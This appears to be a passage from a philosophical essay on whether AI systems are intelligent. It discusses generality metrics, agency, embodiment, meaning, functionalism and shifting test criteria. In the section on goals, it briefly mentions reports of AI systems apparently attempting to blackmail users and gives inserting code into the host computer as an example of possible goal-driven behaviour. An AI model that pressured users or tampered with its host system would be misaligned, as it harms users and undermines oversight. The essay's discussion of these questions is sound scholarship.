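Some philosophers think that no improvement in scoring could produce a meaningful ranking of people and machines. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and say it is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Their definition resembles Legg and Hutter's, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any weighting of the goals and environments would be arbitrary. They say one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while an equally plausible one gives a very different number.

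Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few humans would make. For example, changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition program mislabel it. Critics take such mistakes as proof that the program understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

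By the same reasoning, a high IQ score proves little about a machine. As Brooks warned, abilities that occur together in people may not do so in a machine.

One bizarre failure does not settle much, but not every failure should be excused as strange. When asked how many kiwis Oliver had, models subtracted the five small ones, which suggested that they were following a pattern from other word problems. A mistake of this kind is evidence about how a system works, though an isolated slip may not be.

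Some systems can still be compared without a single scale. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, and higher on seven, so it comes out ahead however one weights them. The choice of weights can change which system ranks higher only when each is better than the other at some ability.

The philosopher Tim Crane reaches a similar conclusion from the meaning of the word "intelligent". Interviewed by Arnold (2026) in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he says that it is an evaluative term, like "moral" or "rational". People can think or act intelligently or unintelligently, and someone who is poor at mathematics may be very good at understanding others. Crane infers that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover, and that there is no scale of intelligence running from a bacterium to a leading philosopher.

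The second conclusion does not follow from the first. "Good at chess" is evaluative too, yet chess players have ratings that predict who will win. They can be ranked on one scale because they all play the same game. If intelligence cannot be measured on one scale, the reason is its variety, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue.

### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose measuring generality, or how well a system performs across many tasks, instead of intelligence. They argue that an engineer can build a robot that plays handball, badminton and polo without assuming that a single "athletic intelligence" underlies all three. They also found that models' scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles did not closely match their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. This is weaker evidence, since people may prefer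 an answer for its style.

Like the critics of the AGI score, they distrust averages. Two systems may each solve half of all tasks, one by solving all the easy ones and the other by solving some hard ones while failing at trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot a system's success rate, ψ(*h*), at each level of difficulty, *h*. They define generality as 1/*S*, where *S* measures how widely the successes are spread:

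S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here *h̄* is the average difficulty of the successes. The formula gives a high score to a system that handles easy tasks reliably and then fails at a clear limit. But a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 has a generality of about 3.5, while a more capable one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 has a generality of about 0.43, only an eighth as much. The formula measures how predictable a system's limits are, so testers would also need to measure how much the system can do.

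Dropping the word "intelligence" does not avoid arbitrary choices, because testers would still have to choose the tasks and decide how difficult each one is. Dhar and colleagues want tests to add new tasks as they emerge. Doing well on new tasks is close to what Gignac and Szodorai mean by intelligence, so the proposal may mostly rename what is being tested.

### Two readings of the same scores

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many disagreements about AI to assumptions that researchers rarely state. Realists, in their terms, think that intelligence is a single capacity that one can measure in any system. Pluralists think that there are many capacities, each tied to a context, with no common measure. Many researchers fall somewhere in between. The paper includes a rubric for identifying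 a researcher's position from, for example, how they design benchmarks and explain failures. Applied to the results above, it suggests these readings:

| Result | Realist reading | Pluralist reading |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 scores 57 and GPT-4 scores 27 | GPT-5 is more intelligent | The total combines abilities that nobody should add up |
| Scores correlate across 591 models | The models share a general capacity | The tests and the training are similar |
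| Larger models do better | Models are approaching general intelligence | Models are improving at particular benchmarks |
| GPT-5 cannot store memories | Engineers have a problem to solve | AI differs from people in kind |

Both positions face difficulties. Realists have to explain how to compare success at different tasks, which Legg and Hutter's formula had trouble doing. Pluralists point to desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by keeping track of distance and direction, a method that would fail in a forest. But if every strategy that suits its surroundings is intelligent, then a calculator qualifies, and Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the word would exclude almost nothing.

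Some evidence could still count against either side. If training a model only on mathematics also made it much better at planning journeys and understanding people, pluralists would have to explain why. If much more capable models still could not store memories, realists would find it harder to call this an engineering problem.

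## Agency, a body and understanding as requirements

Test scores measure how well a system does tasks that somebody set. Some critics think no score could show that a system is intelligent, because an intelligent system also needs goals of its own, a body with needs, or an understanding of the words it uses. Evidence could settle whether a machine meets mild versions of these requirements, but strict versions exclude machines whatever they do.

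### Goals of one's own

Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, suggests that general intelligence requires agency. In his view, a generally intelligent system must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If he is right, a system that only answers questions is not generally intelligent, however good its answers are.

Chen and colleagues conceded in their *Nature* article that language models do not form independent goals or start work unprompted, but argued that autonomy is not part of intelligence, though it matters for moral responsibility. They compared the models to the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that answers accurately but only when asked. Johnson reports that they see the growing autonomy of AI systems as a reason for responsible design, not as an increase in intelligence.

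Conner objects that this barely addresses the concern. The critics claim that general intelligence needs agency, and pointing out that the two are different doesn't refute that claim, since a fire needs fuel even though fire and fuel are different things.

The oracle is also an odd example. In the Greek stories, the priestess at Delphi passed on Apollo's answers, so their accuracy was no evidence of her own intelligence. The comparison is convincing only if the oracle works out its own answers, and working out a hard answer means choosing what to try, noticing that it has failed and trying something else. An intelligent system could wait for questions, but it is much less clear that it could answer hard ones without pursuing any goals.

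A contributor to Leiter Reports gives a more exact account of agency. An experienced painter and a child slapping paint on a canvas might make the same movements, but only the painter's show skill. On this account, a skill is a disposition to succeed intentionally, and someone who acts intentionally represents themselves as doing one thing in order to achieve another. An AI agent therefore acts intentionally only if it represents its steps as means to an end, rather than merely producing steps that happen to help. The contributor sees no barrier in principle to an AI system doing this, and thinks we can find out whether one does without first deciding whether it is conscious.

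The agents of 2026 have weakened the argument that machines lack agency. OpenAI's mathematicians gave 10,000 agents the Navier–Stokes problem but could not have listed all the intermediate results to aim for, because nobody had the proof. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-6 Astra even had to discover what counted as winning. These systems pursue goals adaptively and set themselves smaller goals on the way. But the agents working on Navier–Stokes did not decide for themselves that the problem was worth several days' work.

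It probably does not matter much that a machine does not choose its own goal. An investigator whose employer sends her to find the cause of a plane crash did not choose her goal either, and her work takes just as much intelligence as if she had. People's most basic goals, such as food, safety and company, come from evolution, so if intelligence required goals with no outside source, nobody would be intelligent.

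A milder requirement is that a system should notice when its assigned goal no longer makes sense. Suppose an agent is arranging a dinner for a visiting speaker and reads in an email that the speaker is in hospital. An agent that was only following a plan would still book the table, while one that represented the booking as a means to an end would cancel the dinner, tell the guests and perhaps ask about a new date. Testers would need many such cases, each with a different surprise, because developers could train a system to handle cancelled dinners specifically.

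A system's statements about its own goals are weaker evidence. When another reader of Daily Nous mentioned reports of AI systems that had apparently tried to blackmail their users, someone replied that a chatbot can produce the words "I'm being enslaved! Free me!" without having changed its goals. The same person listed things the chatbots had not done, such as ignoring the user and trying to insert code into the computer they were running on. The list is helpful because the other side can see what kind of behaviour would count as evidence.

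Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, recommend wording that assigns agency to the people who use a system and never to the system. This helps keep human responsibility in view, but it can't settle who or what chose a particular step in a proof, and crediting every step to the users would sometimes be wrong.

### A body with something at stake

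The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that people do not handle everyday situations by consulting facts and rules. Someone who walks into a kitchen notices the pan handle sticking out over the edge of the stove without first listing everything in the room. Dreyfus thought that this sense of what matters comes from having a body, needs and an upbringing, and that the programmers of the rule-based systems he was criticising could never write it all down. Language models partly support his view, since they succeeded where hand-written rules had failed, but they did so without the body he thought necessary.

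Dreyfus drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the first-person point of view. An essay in The Philosopher explains the phenomenologists' idea of the "lived body", which is a person's engagement with the world and not just a causal link to it.

The enactive tradition, which Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson helped to found, starts from much simpler creatures, such as a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is chemically one molecule among many, and it is food only because the bacterium has to keep itself alive. On this view, meaning begins when things can go well or badly for a creature, which they can't for a computer.

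*Computers don't give a damn* (Crane, 2020), a review of Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, takes its title from a complaint by the philosopher John Haugeland. Smith separates reckoning, which computers do superbly, from judgment, which requires a commitment to getting the world right.

Chen and colleagues consider it anthropocentric to require a body for intelligence. They say that people would ascribe intelligence to a disembodied alien that communicated by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not diminish his intelligence. They conclude that intelligence can exist without the ability to move.

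Conner thinks the charge of anthropocentrism is unfair, because he knows of no serious expert who requires a human body, and many are happy to call some molluscs intelligent. He also thinks it is illegitimate to compare Hawking to a brain in a vat, because Hawking had learned to walk, write and steer a college rowing boat before he fell ill, and he always had a body that could feel hunger and pain. The imaginary cases are weak for a similar reason, since a brain in a vat presumably had a body once, and an alien with a radio presumably had ancestors that struggled to survive.

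Children with spinal muscular atrophy are a better example than Hawking. Some of them never crawl or walk, yet they generally do about as well on intelligence tests as other children. So children don't need to move around to develop intelligence. But these children still see, hear, feel and get responses from the people around them, so they don't show that intelligence could develop from text alone.

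Conner argues that a body matters because it lets a system receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt. AI agents already get a kind of feedback when a program fails to run, a proof checker rejects a step, or a game changes after a move. If feedback is what matters, a body is a particularly rich source of it, but not the only one.

Some of the evidence offered to show that intelligence requires a body points to missing information instead. A contributor to Leiter Reports writes that language models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges because they learned from written decisions, which leave out many of the real reasons. If so, the models lack information about how judges behave, and it is hard to see how a body would provide it.

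In the same discussion, the contributor Cottrell described a test in which the statistician Gary Smith asked leading models to draw a possum with five body parts labelled. The drawings were decent, but the labels pointed more or less at random, and "ear" pointed to a foot. Cottrell blamed the models' lack of experience of the world, since any child can find an animal's ear. Another contributor blamed the way developers had attached image components to language models, and predicted that models would probably pass the test within one to three years. If models pass after training on more pictures, still without a body, then their earlier failure was not evidence that intelligence requires a body.

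In ZME Science's *Two neuroscientists explain what you probably get wrong about AI*, one neuroscientist observes that intellectual abilities have proved easier for machines than the abilities children take years to develop by interacting with the world. This could mean that today's machines lack the foundations of thought. But it also shows that a machine can get far in mathematics without first learning physical skills, which counts against the view that all reasoning grows out of bodily skill.

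A direct test would compare two systems with similar amounts of training, one that learned only from text and recordings and one that also learned by acting through a robot. Testers would give both systems problems that need no movement, such as working out from a written description why a shelf collapsed. If the robot-trained system did much better on unfamiliar cases, that would support the embodied view. If the two did equally well, experience of acting would look like one useful source of knowledge among several.

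Whether anything is at stake for a machine is harder to test. Engineers could build a robot that has to keep its own battery charged and whose memory nobody can restore. If it reasoned no better than an otherwise identical robot whose memory was backed up, having something to lose would seem to matter for something other than intelligence. *AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026) draws a related contrast between organisms, which change irreversibly as they live, and software, which people can copy and reset. Belrose infers that AI can never be conscious or have moral status "no matter how intelligent it becomes", which allows for a very intelligent machine with nothing at stake.

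### Words that mean something

Bender argues that language models manipulate only the form of language, and uses research on human conversation to explain why they seem to do more. Readers use what they believe about a writer's knowledge and intentions to infer what the writer meant, although people tend to think that the words themselves contain the meaning. This inference involves imagining a mind behind the text, and people do it by reflex, even when a machine produced the text.

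If Bender is right about readers, our impression that a chatbot understands us is poor evidence that it does, because we would have that impression whether or not it did. But for the same reason, her account of readers can't show that the chatbot doesn't understand, since that would take evidence about the chatbot itself.

Bender gives the example of two sentences, "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" and "The police denied the protestors a permit because they advocated violence". "They" most likely means the police in the first sentence and the protestors in the second, and a translator into French has to use a different pronoun for each. Bender says that patterns of words can approximate the right choice, but that in general making it requires understanding the text and knowing something about society.

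In *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, the educational technologist Stephen Downes (2026) comments on interviews with Bender and four other experts. He complains that they offer differences between people and machines, such as attaching meaning to words, without explaining what makes the difference, and he suspects that they don't know how people do it. Downes believes that people and machines are alike, but the experts' ignorance would not prove it. People could tell that birds fly long before anyone understood how. But they agreed on what flying looked like, and the critics of AI have not said what attaching a meaning to a word would look like in a machine.

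Testers could teach a made-up word to a system with a camera by showing it an unfamiliar kitchen gadget and calling it a "dax". They could then ask it to pick out other daxes, judge whether one would fit in a drawer, and work out what someone means by complaining that a dax is blunt. A system that could only follow patterns among words should fail, because no text mentions daxes. If a system passed, a sceptic could still deny that it understood the word, but would then have to explain what understanding adds to these abilities.

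### Salvaggio's attack on functionalism

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does. Pain, for example, is whatever state typically results from injury and leads to wincing and avoidance, whether it occurs in neurons or in silicon. In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) blames Chen and colleagues' conclusion on functionalism, which he takes to mean that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were.

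Salvaggio objects that passing the bar exam shows only that a model behaves as if it knows the law, and that concluding it does know the law takes a further inference. He also objects that inferring thought from such behaviour is circular. Philosophers proposed signs by which we might recognise thought, and the AI industry turned the list into a "design brief". Because engineers built language models to produce those signs, we can't use the signs to establish that the models think.

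The theory Salvaggio describes is closer to behaviourism, which considers only inputs and outputs. Functionalists also consider inner states and how these affect one another, so they can agree with Block that a look-up table machine is not intelligent, even though it behaves perfectly.

His example of the law also supports functionalism more than he intends. He adds that current systems do not behave as if they know the law in ways that matter to practice, such as valuing truth. A lawyer who knows the law won't cite a case that does not exist. This objection is about what current systems do, so it might not apply to better ones.

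Salvaggio accepts that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. The same seems true of proofs. He thinks many other uses of language are different because the writer has something to convey, and he asks how a model could behave as if it had felt a police baton in its back. It could not, and that is a good reason not to use a model as a witness. But a brilliant lawyer who has never been hit can't give that testimony either, so being unable to give it doesn't show a lack of intelligence.

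The circularity objection holds whenever testers judge a model by the same signs its developers trained it to produce. Schools have the same problem when teachers prepare pupils for a particular exam, and the remedy is to ask something the preparation didn't cover. The counterexample for invariant subspaces meets that condition.

Crane (2026), in *Could 'real existing AI' be sentient?*, makes the related complaint that people who appeal to computational functionalism in the debate about sentience, the capacity to feel, assume what they need to prove. The complaint is just as fair in the debate about intelligence, but it also applies to critics who simply assume that functionalism is false.

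### A single point of view

In the interview with Arnold, Crane endorses an argument that current AI systems have no minds. According to this argument, only an organism with a point of view, perhaps a single, unified one, can have a mind. A language model answers hundreds of thousands of people at once, and if one person gave all those replies, we would think that person was having some sort of breakdown. Nothing in such a system has a single perspective on the world.

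A contributor to Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to in the question "Is it intelligent?" Companies present GPT-4 and GPT-5 as separate things, and users talk as if each conversation were with a different partner. The contributor sees no natural reason to divide the system in these ways, and suggests that we could equally regard all of it as one huge string of electrical activity.

One can answer both by judging a single run of a model rather than the model as a whole. Identical twins develop from the same genome, and nobody thinks something is wrong when they disagree. A model's parameters play a similar role for its many runs, each of which has its own instructions, history and notes. Contradictions between chatbots in different conversations are therefore like disagreements between twins, and only coherence within a single run matters.

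Human points of view are not perfectly unified either. Gilestro, a neurobiologist, describes patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. When experimenters showed the word "walk" only to the right half of a patient's brain, the patient stood up and started walking. Asked why, the patient answered, "I wanted to get a drink". The answer came from the left half, which controls speech and had not seen the word. Gilestro uses the case against Searle, but it is also a problem for Crane's argument. The two halves had different information, yet it would be strange to conclude that the patient had no mind or no intelligence.

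Crane's conclusion is about minds, but his account of intelligence seems to leave more room for machines. He tells Arnold that we apply the concept of intelligence, roughly speaking, to "the performance of cognitive tasks". Read literally, this would let us call Claude's proof intelligent work without deciding whether Claude has a mind. Crane would probably object, because he ties intelligence to thinking and doubts that machines think.

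One could test whether an agent has a unified perspective by telling it a single fact with many consequences. Suppose an agent has been running a small company's export orders for a week and learns that the company's main customer has moved from Berlin to Tokyo. The agent should change the shipping costs, customs forms, call times and invoice language without a separate reminder for each, and it should still be doing so a week later. If it corrected the forms but kept calling at times suited to Berlin, that would be some evidence for Crane's view. Melanie Mitchell notes in The Yale Review that models can answer a question perfectly in one wording and poorly in another, which suggests that their perspective is less stable than a person's.

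### How the old tests lost their standing

Many people think requirements like these change the standard for intelligence once machines meet it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that whenever machines reach an ability once thought uniquely human, we start to see it as merely mechanical. The article also cites a friend of the writer, who thought most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman.

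Gilestro traces the pattern through half a century of AI and cites "Tesler's theorem", the saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The table lists his examples and adds whether anyone has found a way to pass each test with less intelligence than people had assumed it required.

| Test | Machine that met it | How critics then saw it | Easier way to pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue beat Kasparov, 1997 | Mere calculation | Yes, very fast search |
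| Go | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, 2016 | Pattern recognition | Partly, since later programs won while missing a basic feature of the game |
| Conversation | GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test, 2025 | Only conversational ability | Yes, a persona and small talk |
| Bar exam | GPT-4, with a score reported in the top tenth | Memorisation | Possibly, from similar questions in the training data |
| Mathematical olympiad | Gemini solved five of six problems, 2025 | Not clearly new | None established |

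We know how Deep Blue could win at chess without general intelligence, but nobody has described a comparable way to solve new olympiad problems. Anyone who dismisses the olympiad result as confidently as the chess result is therefore relying on a suspicion.

Scientific American also suggests that the idea of artificial general intelligence caught on because it shifted attention from imitating people to competence across many fields. That raised the standard, but it was also a sensible response to Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

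### The mimicry trap

Gilestro calls the suspicious kind of revision the "mimicry trap". People fall into it when they admit that a performance is good but switch from asking what the performer can do to asking what it is. They then call the performance mere imitation, and no better performance could change their minds. Long Now's *Life Intelligence Consciousness* describes the most extreme form of this attitude, which holds that whatever a model does, it can only be an imitation of an intelligent being.

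Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved woman in Boston whose book of poems came out in 1773. Many people refused to believe that an African woman could have written them, so the book included a statement by eighteen prominent Bostonians that she had. Thomas Jefferson still dismissed her work. Gilestro stresses that the moral situations are not comparable, since Wheatley was a human being whose personhood others denied to justify slavery. He compares only the reasoning, in which a belief about what someone is determines in advance how others interpret what they do.

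The comparison is still imperfect. Jefferson disparaged the quality of the poems, calling them "below the dignity of criticism", whereas critics of AI often accept that the output is excellent. But the example shows how a confident prior belief can make evidence useless.

Gilestro also examines a 2025 study in which Loru and colleagues asked six language models and a group of people to judge the credibility of news sources. The models agreed with a professional rating service on 85 to 97 per cent of the unreliable sources, while the people did about as well as chance. Loru and colleagues nevertheless warned of an illusion of knowledge, because the models relied on associations between words. Gilestro replies that nobody treated the people's failure as proof that they lacked judgment.

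He is right about the double standard, but the warning is reasonable. The models' training data probably contained many opinions about well-known news sites, so a model could match the ratings by repeating a site's reputation. Researchers could test this by having the models rate new sites that nobody had reviewed.

Gilestro overstates his case about contamination. He calls this objection "unfalsifiable by design", since a critic can always say that something similar was in the data. Later, he describes how researchers ran an AI system on 700 open Erdős problems and searched its reasoning for signs of copied solutions, and he concludes that the concern can be investigated. His second view is right, as Zhang and colleagues' new arithmetic problems had already shown.

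His checklist for detecting the trap includes whether the critic would apply the same standard to people, whether the criteria changed after a machine met them, and what evidence would change the critic's mind. Floridi's denial that AI has any intelligence does badly on the last question, as does the enactive claim if it means that only living things can be intelligent.

A requirement that no machine could ever meet may still be correct, however. A perfect copy of a Vermeer is not a Vermeer, because being a Vermeer depends on who painted it, though the copy may be just as good a painting. Someone who insists that intelligence requires a living body or an evolutionary past is treating being intelligent like being a Vermeer. They can define the word that way, but they can't also cite a machine's mistakes as support, since a machine that made none would fail their definition too. The definition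 also departs from how people usually talk about intelligence. As Gilestro points out, people call octopuses intelligent because of the problems they solve, although their nervous systems evolved separately from ours.

### When it is fair to drop a test

A test that only provides evidence can lose its value when someone finds an easier way to pass it. Banks relied more heavily on watermarks before forgers learned to imitate them. A bank that adds another check is not being unfair to forgers, nor is it concluding that every note with a watermark is fake. Similarly, chess stopped being good evidence of a machine's general intelligence after Deep Blue, but this did not rule out that a chess-playing machine could be intelligent.

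People can still treat chess as a sign of ability in other people without applying a double standard, because a human player cannot win the way Deep Blue did. CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a discussion between Melanie Mitchell and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, extends Brooks's warning to the bar exam and the medical licensing exam.

Timing also helps to distinguish a fair revision of the criteria from an evasion. Bender accepts that in 1950 open-ended conversation would have seemed very good evidence of thinking. By 1966, ELIZA had shown that a few simple rules could give an impression of understanding, and in 1981 Block published his argument about the look-up table machine. These doubts about the Turing test were decades old when GPT-4.5 passed it in 2025. Critics who had already voiced them did not change their criteria to avoid the result, although someone who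 raised them only afterwards may have.

Sentences like the one about the police and the protestors have a similar history. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of them as an alternative to Turing's, assuming that nobody could pass it without common sense. By 2019, language models were getting about 90 per cent right. Researchers then found that associations between words gave away some of the answers, and wrote new questions with many of these clues removed. This revision was fair because they had identified the shortcut and shown that it worked, and a better system could still pass the new test.

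Anyone who wants to replace a test should therefore do four things:

1. Say before the next result what would count as success.
2. Name the easier way of passing the old test, and check whether the machine could have used it.
3. Apply the new standard to people, including those who cannot move, remember or speak well.
4. Say how far a success would change their mind, and keep to it.

The first rule also restrains people who are eager to declare success. Under an agreement made in October 2025, an independent panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI that it has reached artificial general intelligence, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on the outcome. Scientific American quotes OpenAI's definition as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires agency, so the Oracle of Delphi would not qualify.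 But it does not specify which jobs count, how much help people may give, or how autonomous the system must be. If the panel settles these questions only after seeing the system, whichever company loses can say that the criteria changed.

The second rule makes it hard to dismiss the mathematical results of 2026, since blind search cannot explain them. Critics who can't name another easy way to find such proofs may still believe one exists, just as people suspected long before Deep Blue that there was an easy way to play chess. Until they find it, they should count the proofs as some evidence of intelligence and say which result would persuade them, such as an agent that runs a household for a month, or one that invents a theory without being asked to.
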